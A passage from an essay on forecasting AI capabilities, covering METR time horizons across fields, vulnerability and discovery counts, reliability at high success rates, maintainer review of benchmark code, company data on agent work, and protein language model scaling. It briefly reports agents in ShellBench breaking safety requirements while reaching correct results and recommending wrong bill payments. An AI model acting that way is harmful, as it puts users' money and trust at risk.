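A forecaster could instead measure each field separately, without using loss. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) does this by applying the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Most of these publish a model's total score but not its result on each task, so METR assumed that success falls with task length about as it does on its own suite (a β of 0.6) and looked for the horizon that would reproduce the total. This shortcut can produce large errors when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length. METR used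 a separate method for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, because the time between failures already works as a kind of horizon.

The table gives the main results. The last column shows how much horizons would grow if each rate held for five years.

| Field | Horizon compared with software | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | similar | about 3 months | about 1,000,000× |
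| Software and research tasks | – | about 4 months | about 33,000× |
| Computer use (operating a screen or web browser) | 40–100 times shorter | similar to software | similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months | 8× |

Computer use is the easier case for someone relying on the overall trend. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind the leading fields. If every field grew at the same rate, a forecaster could date a capability in each field by adding that field's lag to the date for software, and ignoring the lag would put the forecast off by a couple of years.

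No fixed lag can correct for the gap between driving and mathematics, because the two improve at different rates and the gap widens every month. Driving was still improving exponentially, though, and METR found no field with clearly slower-than-exponential growth. That finding is evidence against the view that progress is confined to programming.

The sample of fields is narrow, however. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks hardly test the skills either requires. It also had little data on fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether those horizons would catch up or stall. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect AI to improve at soon, which would make AI seem to advance quickly at everything.

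AI models have improved at computer use since then. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) includes an Anthropic table in which Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of one of the computer-use tests. The score is a percentage on a revised test, so no one can place it on METR's chart or calculate a new doubling time from it. It is some evidence that computer use is catching up, and it makes a stall look unlikely.

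A time horizon makes no sense in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on video clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR concluded that video length was a poor measure of difficulty and left the result out of its main comparison. Pay is also a poor measure. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. So even within software, no established trend supports a forecast that moves from "tasks worth $100" to "tasks worth $10,000".

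AI agents' skills also differ within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete different parts of the company's research work unaided. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, did considerably worse at launching them, and succeeded only 25% of the time at writing software for serving models to users. By broader category, the success rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

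If the monitoring and serving tasks took people equally long, and METR's usual slope applied, 79% and 25% would be four doublings apart. At four months per doubling, the same agents would need 16 months to become as good at serving software as they are at monitoring. This estimate is rough because the tasks probably differ in length. By this estimate, even within one company, one kind of employee and one set of agents, the date for "AI can do this research work" differs by more than a year depending on which part of the work is meant.

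Models with similar overall scores can also differ in how well they do particular work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capability index, yet Astra's average grade was 17 points lower than Fable's, and neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An index value chosen to mark the point where one of them could do Epoch's work would therefore be wrong for the other.

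### Where discoveries have sped up

The benchmarks all measure performance on problems with known answers. New discoveries provide a different kind of evidence. If one overall trend governed every skill, discoveries that AI can help with should have become more frequent in many fields at about the same time. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR collected public records in August 2026 to look for this pattern, taking January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might become visible.

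The clearest change was in software security. The table gives the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in four sets of software, with the 2026 count scaled to a full year.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to | Yearly rate against 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8× | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11× | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8× | 37 |
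| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5× | 26 |

AI is credited with much of the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities at cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source programs, but with only 1.3% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities. Some finders may not mention the tools they used, and companies may also have hired more people to look for vulnerabilities. The number of the most serious vulnerabilities has generally increased less than the number of minor ones. In one database, vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10% from one half-year to the next, while disclosures rose by 45%. However, exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

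Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August. New combinatorics preprints roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is a poor measure of discoveries. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, and in its survey METR treated this as weak evidence of acceleration. The wave of AI proofs that autumn came too late for the survey, and mathematics would now be much nearer to security than to the middle of the range.

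The third group of records, improvements to algorithms, had not clearly accelerated. METR looked at seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a commercial program for solving scheduling and planning problems, and the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. AI set some records. An AI system cut the training time of a small image-recognition network by about 23%, and five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun came from AI, but people had made improvements of that size before.

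The survey describes this as puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried. The survey offers four possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may spend far more on running AI in some fields than in others. Some problems may suit language models better, either because labs trained the models for such work or because of the nature of the problems. Companies may keep discoveries secret, which seems especially likely for methods that make AI training cheaper. Some fields may also keep better records, which makes an acceleration easier to see.

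Spending complicates trend forecasts. If progress in security accelerated mainly because companies bought a great deal of computing time to search for bugs, its timing depended on a budget decision as well as on the models' ability. A model might already be able to make discoveries in a neglected field where no one has paid for the computing time to try.

### Does quick checking explain the differences?

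A popular explanation for why some skills advance faster is that success at them is easier to check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes at a task. In programming, a computer can test each attempt in seconds. If an expert had to spend half an hour grading each attempt, a million attempts would take 500,000 hours, or 250 working years. When a model chooses a research direction, even an expert may not know for a year whether the choice was good, and by then luck will have affected the outcome.

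AI has broadly advanced faster on verifiable tasks, meaning those with quick, automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics. Tasks that depend on judgement are much harder to check this way, and METR added some to its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues had models grade philosophical arguments and design new tests of AI, which METR researchers then scored. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also graded the arguments less well than people did.

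But Newsroom America also reports that the models had improved at designing tests. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no test was useful, unless a test can pass METR's bar without being worth using. Either way, AI judgement was weak in late 2026, and the ratings suggest it was improving.

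No one can turn those ratings into a date for judgement, because they supply none of the numbers that the date formula needs. The number of doublings between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown, so the forecaster has no growth rate, and the next step up the scale might take six months or six years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

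The selection of benchmark tasks may also explain part of the association between verifiability and measured progress. METR points out that these tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Naam similarly complains that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined work. Where checking takes many resources, researchers have little data, and they would miss fast progress as easily as slow progress.

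The algorithm records are a stronger objection. A stopwatch is a quick, objective check, yet those records had not accelerated. Secrecy may explain some of this, and so may a lack of room for improvement, since people have worked on some of these programs for over a decade and a fast check doesn't help if there are few better answers left to find. Driving is also fairly easy to check, in that a crash or a human takeover is obvious. But the car has to cover real miles. If it fails once every 1,000 miles, developers must wait about 1,000 miles for each new failure to learn from, and that distance grows as the system improves.

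Quick checking seems to help a lot when attempts also take few resources and there is much left to discover. This is a good reason not to apply the doubling time for programming to judgement, but it doesn't provide a doubling time for judgement. Tasks that require judgement can also become quick to check. A lab might break a vague assignment into parts that a program can test, or train another model to grade the work. If the grader is good enough, a skill that had been improving slowly could begin to improve as fast as programming.

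### The slowest skill sets the date

Most milestones people care about need several skills together. A model that runs a laboratory has to write code, plan experiments, handle equipment and notice when a result looks wrong. If it needs all of them, and each grows at its own rate, the waiting time is the longest of the separate waits:

waiting time = the largest value of [doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)] among the skills.

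Suppose a milestone requires two skills, each four doublings short of its threshold. One doubles every four months and will reach its threshold in 16 months. The other doubles every 20 months and will take 80, so the milestone is 80 months away. A forecast that extrapolates only the fast skill will be more than five years too early, even if its curve fits the data perfectly.

Averaging the skills into an index doesn't solve the problem. The fast skill gains 0.25 doublings a month and the slow one 0.05, so an index that weights them equally gains 0.15, a doubling time of 6.7 months. The table shows both skills and the index.

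| Months from now | Fast skill | Slow skill | Index | Milestone reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 doublings | 0.8 | 2.4 | no |
| 27 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 4 | no |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 12 | yes |

The index doubles four times in 27 months, by which time the slow skill has completed only a third of its growth. Most of the index's gain comes from further progress on a skill that was already good enough. The error is larger if the benchmarks in the index are mostly programming and mathematics. With nine-tenths of the weight on the fast skill, the index passes four doublings after about 17 months.

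A forecaster could fix this by setting the threshold at 12 doublings of the index, which would give the correct 80 months. But finding that number requires first working out the wait for each skill, which makes the index unnecessary. The correction also fails if one rate changes. If the fast skill's doubling time drops to two months, the index reaches 12 doublings in about 44 months, but the milestone still takes 80 months.

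A milestone that needs several skills is also less likely to come early when nobody knows which skill will be slowest. If it needs five skills, and each has an even chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all five are ready is 3% if they are independent. In practice they are not, because a better training method tends to improve many skills at once, so the true chance would be higher. It would still be below 50% unless all five skills arrived together. METR similarly says that the date when AI research or the wider economy is automated will probably depend on the last skills to be automated.

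### When the slow skill stops mattering

The calculation that gives 80 months assumes that nothing replaces the slow skill. Developers have strong reasons to look for a replacement, so 80 months is not necessarily the cautious forecast.

A forecast of when AI agents will be able to use computers could go wrong by treating accurate clicking as essential. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined, so a forecaster might measure how fast models are getting better at clicking and wait for them to become reliable. But a software company could let an agent send commands directly to its program, which would remove the need to click for some tasks. This wouldn't fix every failure, since METR notes that models also did poorly on a web test where they could read the page's underlying structure.

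If such a tool removed the slow skill from the two-skill milestone today, the wait would be 16 months instead of 80. If the tool appeared after 30 months, the milestone would arrive then, since the fast skill would have been ready for over a year. A better training method could have much the same effect even if the milestone still required the slow skill. If a new method cut the slow skill's doubling time from 20 months to four after the first of its four doublings, the other three would take a year, and the milestone would arrive after 32 months. No one could have predicted any of these dates from the slow skill's past growth.

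A person can also supply the missing skill, as when a technician handles the laboratory equipment. Whether the team's result counts then depends on how the forecaster worded the milestone, and "AI makes a discovery" doesn't specify how much human help is allowed.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks missing new skills is the more serious danger. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extending a trend is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard. For tasks it can't do at all, he argues, forecasters who start from present abilities tend to picture the same systems performing slightly better, and so underestimate what comes next. He cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of things AI could do at the time, which doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics,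 the abilities that stood out in 2025.

Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, language models could affect about 20% of tasks by share of wages, and automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and saving about 15% of the cost of each would raise output by roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for improved versions of today's language models. But the calculation keeps the 20% fixed even as AI acquires new skills. If new skills raised that share to 60%, the same arithmetic would give 2.4%, before any change in the savings on each task.

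Scores near zero cause a related error. Suppose the best model's score on a robotics test improves from 1% to 2% in a year. A straight line through those two scores reaches 90% after another 88 years, while a logistic curve through them gets there in less than nine. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because two low scores provide almost no evidence about the shape of the curve. It is reasonable to say that models are bad at the task and leave the date open.

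For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain instead. The brain runs on an estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a system with human abilities, given a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Leading models passed that amount of compute around 2023, but they lack the algorithm. Erdil guesses that the total computation needed to find one lies between what researchers have already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. If the researchers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives them a chance of up to about 20% of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this for doubts about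 the model and then argues that the true figure is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The estimate rests on a very wide range and an arbitrary assumption about how to spread the probability within it. Even so, unlike a trend line, the approach can assign a sensible probability to something AI has never done. It also gives a rough order in which capabilities will arrive. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has a large advantage in data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. He therefore predicted that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than many economists thought, and that perception and movement would be harder. The fast progress in mathematics since his prediction, and the slow progress in driving before it, fit that order.

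Even if forecasters know the order in which capabilities will arrive, they still don't know when each one will. Erdil's argument would be equally right whether mathematics preceded laboratory work by one year or by fifteen. When models already have part of a skill, a forecaster can at least measure how fast it is improving and check that rate against new models every few months. A skill they lack has no rate to measure yet, and using the rate for programming assumes that the new skill will improve for the same reasons.

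## From test scores to dependable work

A forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will gain a skill may still be wrong about when people can rely on it at work. In May 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Anson Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. Ho's main explanation for email was that models lack context. A model can write a polite reply to a job enquiry, but it has no information about what the two people said over lunch or which jobs its user would consider. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording its user's conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and most people would have to get used to the idea.

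Goals are also less clear at work than on a test. Lee notes that people sometimes don't know what needs doing, change their aims partway through, and disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. More capable models don't necessarily handle this better. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what its user wanted, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

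ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, comes closer to ordinary work. Agents handle personal tasks using emails, calendars and receipts, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time. About a tenth of the attempts that got the right result broke a safety requirement along the way, which checking only the result would have missed.

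How often an agent has to succeed depends on what its mistakes cost. If a success saves an amount S and a failure costs an amount C, the agent is worth using when its success rate is above

C / (C + S).

Suppose an AI agent saves $100 each time it succeeds. It breaks even at a 50% success rate if each failure costs $100, but it needs a 99% success rate if each failure costs $9,900.

### How far reliable work lags behind

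The time horizons in most forecasts are for a 50% success rate. To estimate how far a 99% horizon lags behind, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. By this rule of exponential decay, an agent whose 50% horizon, or half-life, is h has a horizon at any other success rate p of

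h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. A factor of 69 is 6.1 doublings. The 99% horizon therefore reaches any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 43 months after it if the doubling time is seven months.

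METR's measurements at 80% success partly test Ord's model, which predicts a threefold gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons. METR's original study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 minutes at 50% and 15 at 80%, a fourfold gap. In March 2026 METR reported about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a gap of less than threefold. For Claude Mythos Preview, the critic Gary Marcus gives about 16 hours at 50% in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Naam gives 4 hours at 80% in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which makes the gap about fourfold. A logistic curve with METR's usual slope (a β of 0.6) implies a fivefold gap. Most of these gaps are somewhat wider than Ord's model predicts.

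Small differences at 80% become large ones at 99%. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. When the risk falls, more of the failures come early, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than the constant-risk model predicts, and more reliable on very long ones. The table applies three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

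| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Lag of 99% behind 50%, doubling every 3.6 months | Lag, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 28 months | 54 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 37 months | 71 months |

Ord reports an even larger disagreement between the fitted curves, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and concludes that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't necessarily reduce that uncertainty, because if one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model can't score above 99%.

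The risk may not fall during a task at all. Suppose some tasks are easy for AI and others are hard, and each has its own constant risk per minute. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easy kind, so the overall curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the usual shape can't rule out a constant or even a rising risk. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, and Zhao found that they didn't clearly show a falling risk for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's older release, they suggested a rising risk, under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

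Other models share some of GPT-5's tendency to pass or fail the same task every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs in a row have an even chance of all succeeding. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, but it would be four times shorter if every task carried the same constant risk of failure. The agents were therefore more consistent on each task than one would expect from their average success rate, and someone who knows which tasks they handle well could trust them with much longer work than the lengths in the 99% column.

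An automatic check can also compensate for low reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then seven attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, without any extra doublings. But repeated attempts don't help on a task the agent always fails, and without a check nobody knows which answer to keep. The lag of 22 months or more applies best to work in which the first answer has to be right and nobody can easily check it.

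### When maintainers review the code

Code that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, which scores each solution by running tests. In real projects, a maintainer responsible for the software reads each proposed change and decides whether to accept it.

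METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and had them review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

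Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The acceptance rate, averaged over the five models, was 24 percentage points below the test score. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which a later revision could fix. Other changes broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

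Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to confirm one fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works. METR looked for this in 27 of the problems and found it in one.

A rejection rate of one half corresponds to a fairly short delay when measured in doublings. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and the adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%. On a logistic curve with METR's usual slope, raising a success rate from 32% to 56% takes 1.7 doublings, which is six months at the fast doubling time and a year at the slow one. This assumes that acceptance improves with capability as test scores do. METR found some evidence that acceptance improves more slowly, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only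 models that had led the field at release.

The comparison with people also disadvantages the models, because each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The study gives forecasters a reason to raise the threshold when the milestone is code that a project will accept.

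### Epoch AI's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the context they needed and use the right tools, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

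In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top average to 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let a model decide when its work is finished.

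The best score rose by 17 points in about a month. With only 11 tasks, two tasks going from zero to full marks would produce about the same rise, so it is too early to call it a trend. The scores also average partial credit. Someone still has to find and fix the faults in a report that earns 82%, and finding them can take longer than fixing them.

Benchmark scores are better than results like these partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues add that designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what a job requires, and that companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

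### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have better evidence about everyday use, because they can see what happens when their own staff give work to AI. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In the method that OpenAI described in September, an AI agent classifies each session as a success or a failure, and sessions with an uncertain outcome don't count. The task lengths are estimates rather than measured times of people doing the tasks. Over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

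Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This could distort the trend in either direction. As researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But researchers may also come to trust the agents with harder work, in which case the success rate would understate their progress.

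OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents useful at these success rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. A researcher who can quickly recognise a failed attempt loses little, so even a 35% success rate can be high enough to make an agent worth using. The same agents would be useless for a job where a failure went unnoticed for a month.

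### Naam's case that benchmarks are pulling away from work

Naam uses the company data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasters who convert capability-index scores into METR's hours get roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

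A constant gap of 33 times would only push forecast dates back, by about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's Thomas Kwa predicted something like this in a 2025 comment on Ho's essay, saying that benchmarks closer to economic output would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam thinks, no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

The size of the gap depends partly on whose working time counts. METR times people who come to a task with little context, and Naam acknowledges that METR thought an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI's lengths are estimates of how long "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, the definition could account for up to a factor of ten, and the gap at OpenAI could be as small as a factor of 3.3, or six months. If it means a newcomer, the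 gap is still a factor of 33.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 4 hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The ratio reaches 33 only by converting newer models' scores into horizons, and nobody has checked that conversion at such lengths. The newer models probably have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, so 15 is likely too low.

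Naam's 16-minute estimate is cautious. It is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. It may still be too high, because an automatic classifier may count some flawed work as a success. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Naam is probably right that agents' dependable range in real work is much shorter than the charts suggest, but a factor of 33 is more precise than the data allow.

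A horizon of nine or 16 minutes may also make the agents look weaker than they are. If company tasks have the same flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's suite, a modest improvement could raise an 80% horizon from nine minutes to half an hour in a few months, and the ratio between the benchmark horizon and this one would shrink just as quickly.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Google has published figures for only one period, so the claim depends on OpenAI's. OpenAI gives success rates in both March and October for two task lengths, which can be treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives these rough horizons.

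| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon of OpenAI's agents grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while their 80% horizon hardly grew, which is Naam's point. But the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours, so they depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months. Doing slightly worse on long tasks would make the agents look much more reliable on short ones. The success rate on ten-minute tasks would be better evidence than any curve through these two points, provided researchers kept delegating the same kind of ten-minute task.

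METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns well-specified tasks and Naam's complaint is about messier ones. Both could be right, but they support very different forecasts. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes 4.9 doublings. At METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would do a day's work with 80% reliability in about a year and a half. At 19 months per doubling, it would take nearly eight years.

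## Models trained on biological data: where scaling has and has not helped

Most of the measurements so far come from models trained on text and code. Biologists have trained models of similar design on proteins, and within a few years the largest grew from millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to tens of billions. On one standard test, performance improved with size at first and then declined, while on other tests it is still improving.

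A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, made from 20 kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein becomes a string in a 20-letter alphabet. The order of the letters largely determines what shape the chain folds into and what it does. A protein language model is trained on millions or billions of these strings. Some models learn to fill in hidden letters from the letters on both sides, and others learn to predict each letter from the ones before it. Training lowers the model's loss, as it does for text, without labels for what each protein does.

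### How researchers test a model on mutations

A model that has learned which sequences survive in nature might also recognise the mutations that would break a protein. Biologists call how well a variant works its fitness. To predict it, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the mutant letter and the natural one at the same position:

score = ln p(mutant) − ln p(natural)

A mutation with a score near zero is probably harmless, and one with a strongly negative score is probably damaging. Researchers call this a zero-shot prediction because the model has seen no laboratory measurements of the protein's variants.

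The correct answers come from deep mutational scanning, in which experimenters make thousands of variants of one protein and measure, for example, how fast cells carrying each one grow. The usual benchmark, ProteinGym, includes 217 of these experiments in its main set, with about 2.4 million variants, according to *ProtLingo* (2026). The result for each experiment is Spearman's rank correlation,

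ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's rank in the model's list and its rank in the laboratory's. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. If a model ranks five mutations correctly except that it puts the best one fourth, the correlation is 0.4, which is roughly what good models that use only sequences average on ProteinGym.

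### The plateau and the decline

Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, pointed out in 2025 that performance on this test levels off at around one billion parameters and falls beyond about five billion. The pattern appears in several families of models, and the table gives three examples from *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

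| Family | Sizes that do better | Larger sizes that do worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 and 3 billion | 10 and 46 billion |

The average decline is small, but extrapolating from the smaller models would still have produced a poor forecast. On ProteinGym's public leaderboard, ESM2's correlation rises from 0.32 at 35 million parameters to 0.41 at 650 million. If each doubling of size had continued to add the same amount, the 15-billion-parameter model would have scored about 0.51 instead of 0.40.

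Much simpler methods do nearly as well. One is to collect a protein's relatives from other species, line them up, and count how often each letter appears at each position. Hou and colleagues tried this on 154 of the experiments and got an average correlation of about 0.36 without a neural network. The best methods combine such relatives with a neural network or with the protein's three-dimensional structure. PoET-2, the model in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025), retrieves related sequences before making a prediction, and it set a record for zero-shot prediction of mutation effects. MSA Pairformer, the model in *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer*, also uses relatives. With about a hundredth of the parameters, it beat the largest ESM2 by six percentage points at predicting which parts of a folded protein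 touch, and it also predicted mutation effects well.

Better training methods can also greatly reduce the compute a model needs. In *No Generation without Representation* (2026), a small model called Proust scored 0.39 on ProteinGym after the equivalent of 40 hours of computing on one modern chip. Competing models used 50 to 200 times as much compute. If training compute doubles every five and a half months, as it has for leading AI models in general, that difference equals 31 to 42 months of growth, which brought little or no improvement on this test.

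### Why larger models rank mutations worse

Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the amino acids that occur in natural proteins, and larger models do this better. But the probabilities of the 20 amino acids at each position must add up to one, so any probability the natural one gains comes from the other 19. Hou and colleagues argue that a model that is almost certain of every natural amino acid therefore predicts that almost every mutation is disastrous, and its predictions no longer distinguish the positions that matter from those that don't.

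As an invented example of the effect, suppose a protein has a critical position, where most mutations destroy the protein, and a tolerant position, where most do no harm. The table was calculated with the remaining probability split equally among the 19 other amino acids.

| Model | Probability of the natural letter (critical / tolerant) | Score of a mutation (critical / tolerant) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
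| Too small | 6% / 5% | −0.2 / 0 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 90% / 10% | −5.1 / −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Overconfident | 99% / 98% | −7.5 / −6.8 | 0.7 |

The overconfident model has the lowest loss of the three because it predicts the natural letters best. It still ranks the critical position first, but by such a small margin that ordinary errors in the probabilities could reverse the order.

Mutations in the human protein PTEN can contribute to cancer. In the laboratory, about 20% of the mutations were damaging and the rest had little effect. The 150-million-parameter version of the protein model ESM2 reproduced that split, and its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth. The smallest version, with 8 million parameters, scored nearly all mutations as harmless, and the largest, with 15 billion, scored most as harmful. Both had correlations below 0.3.

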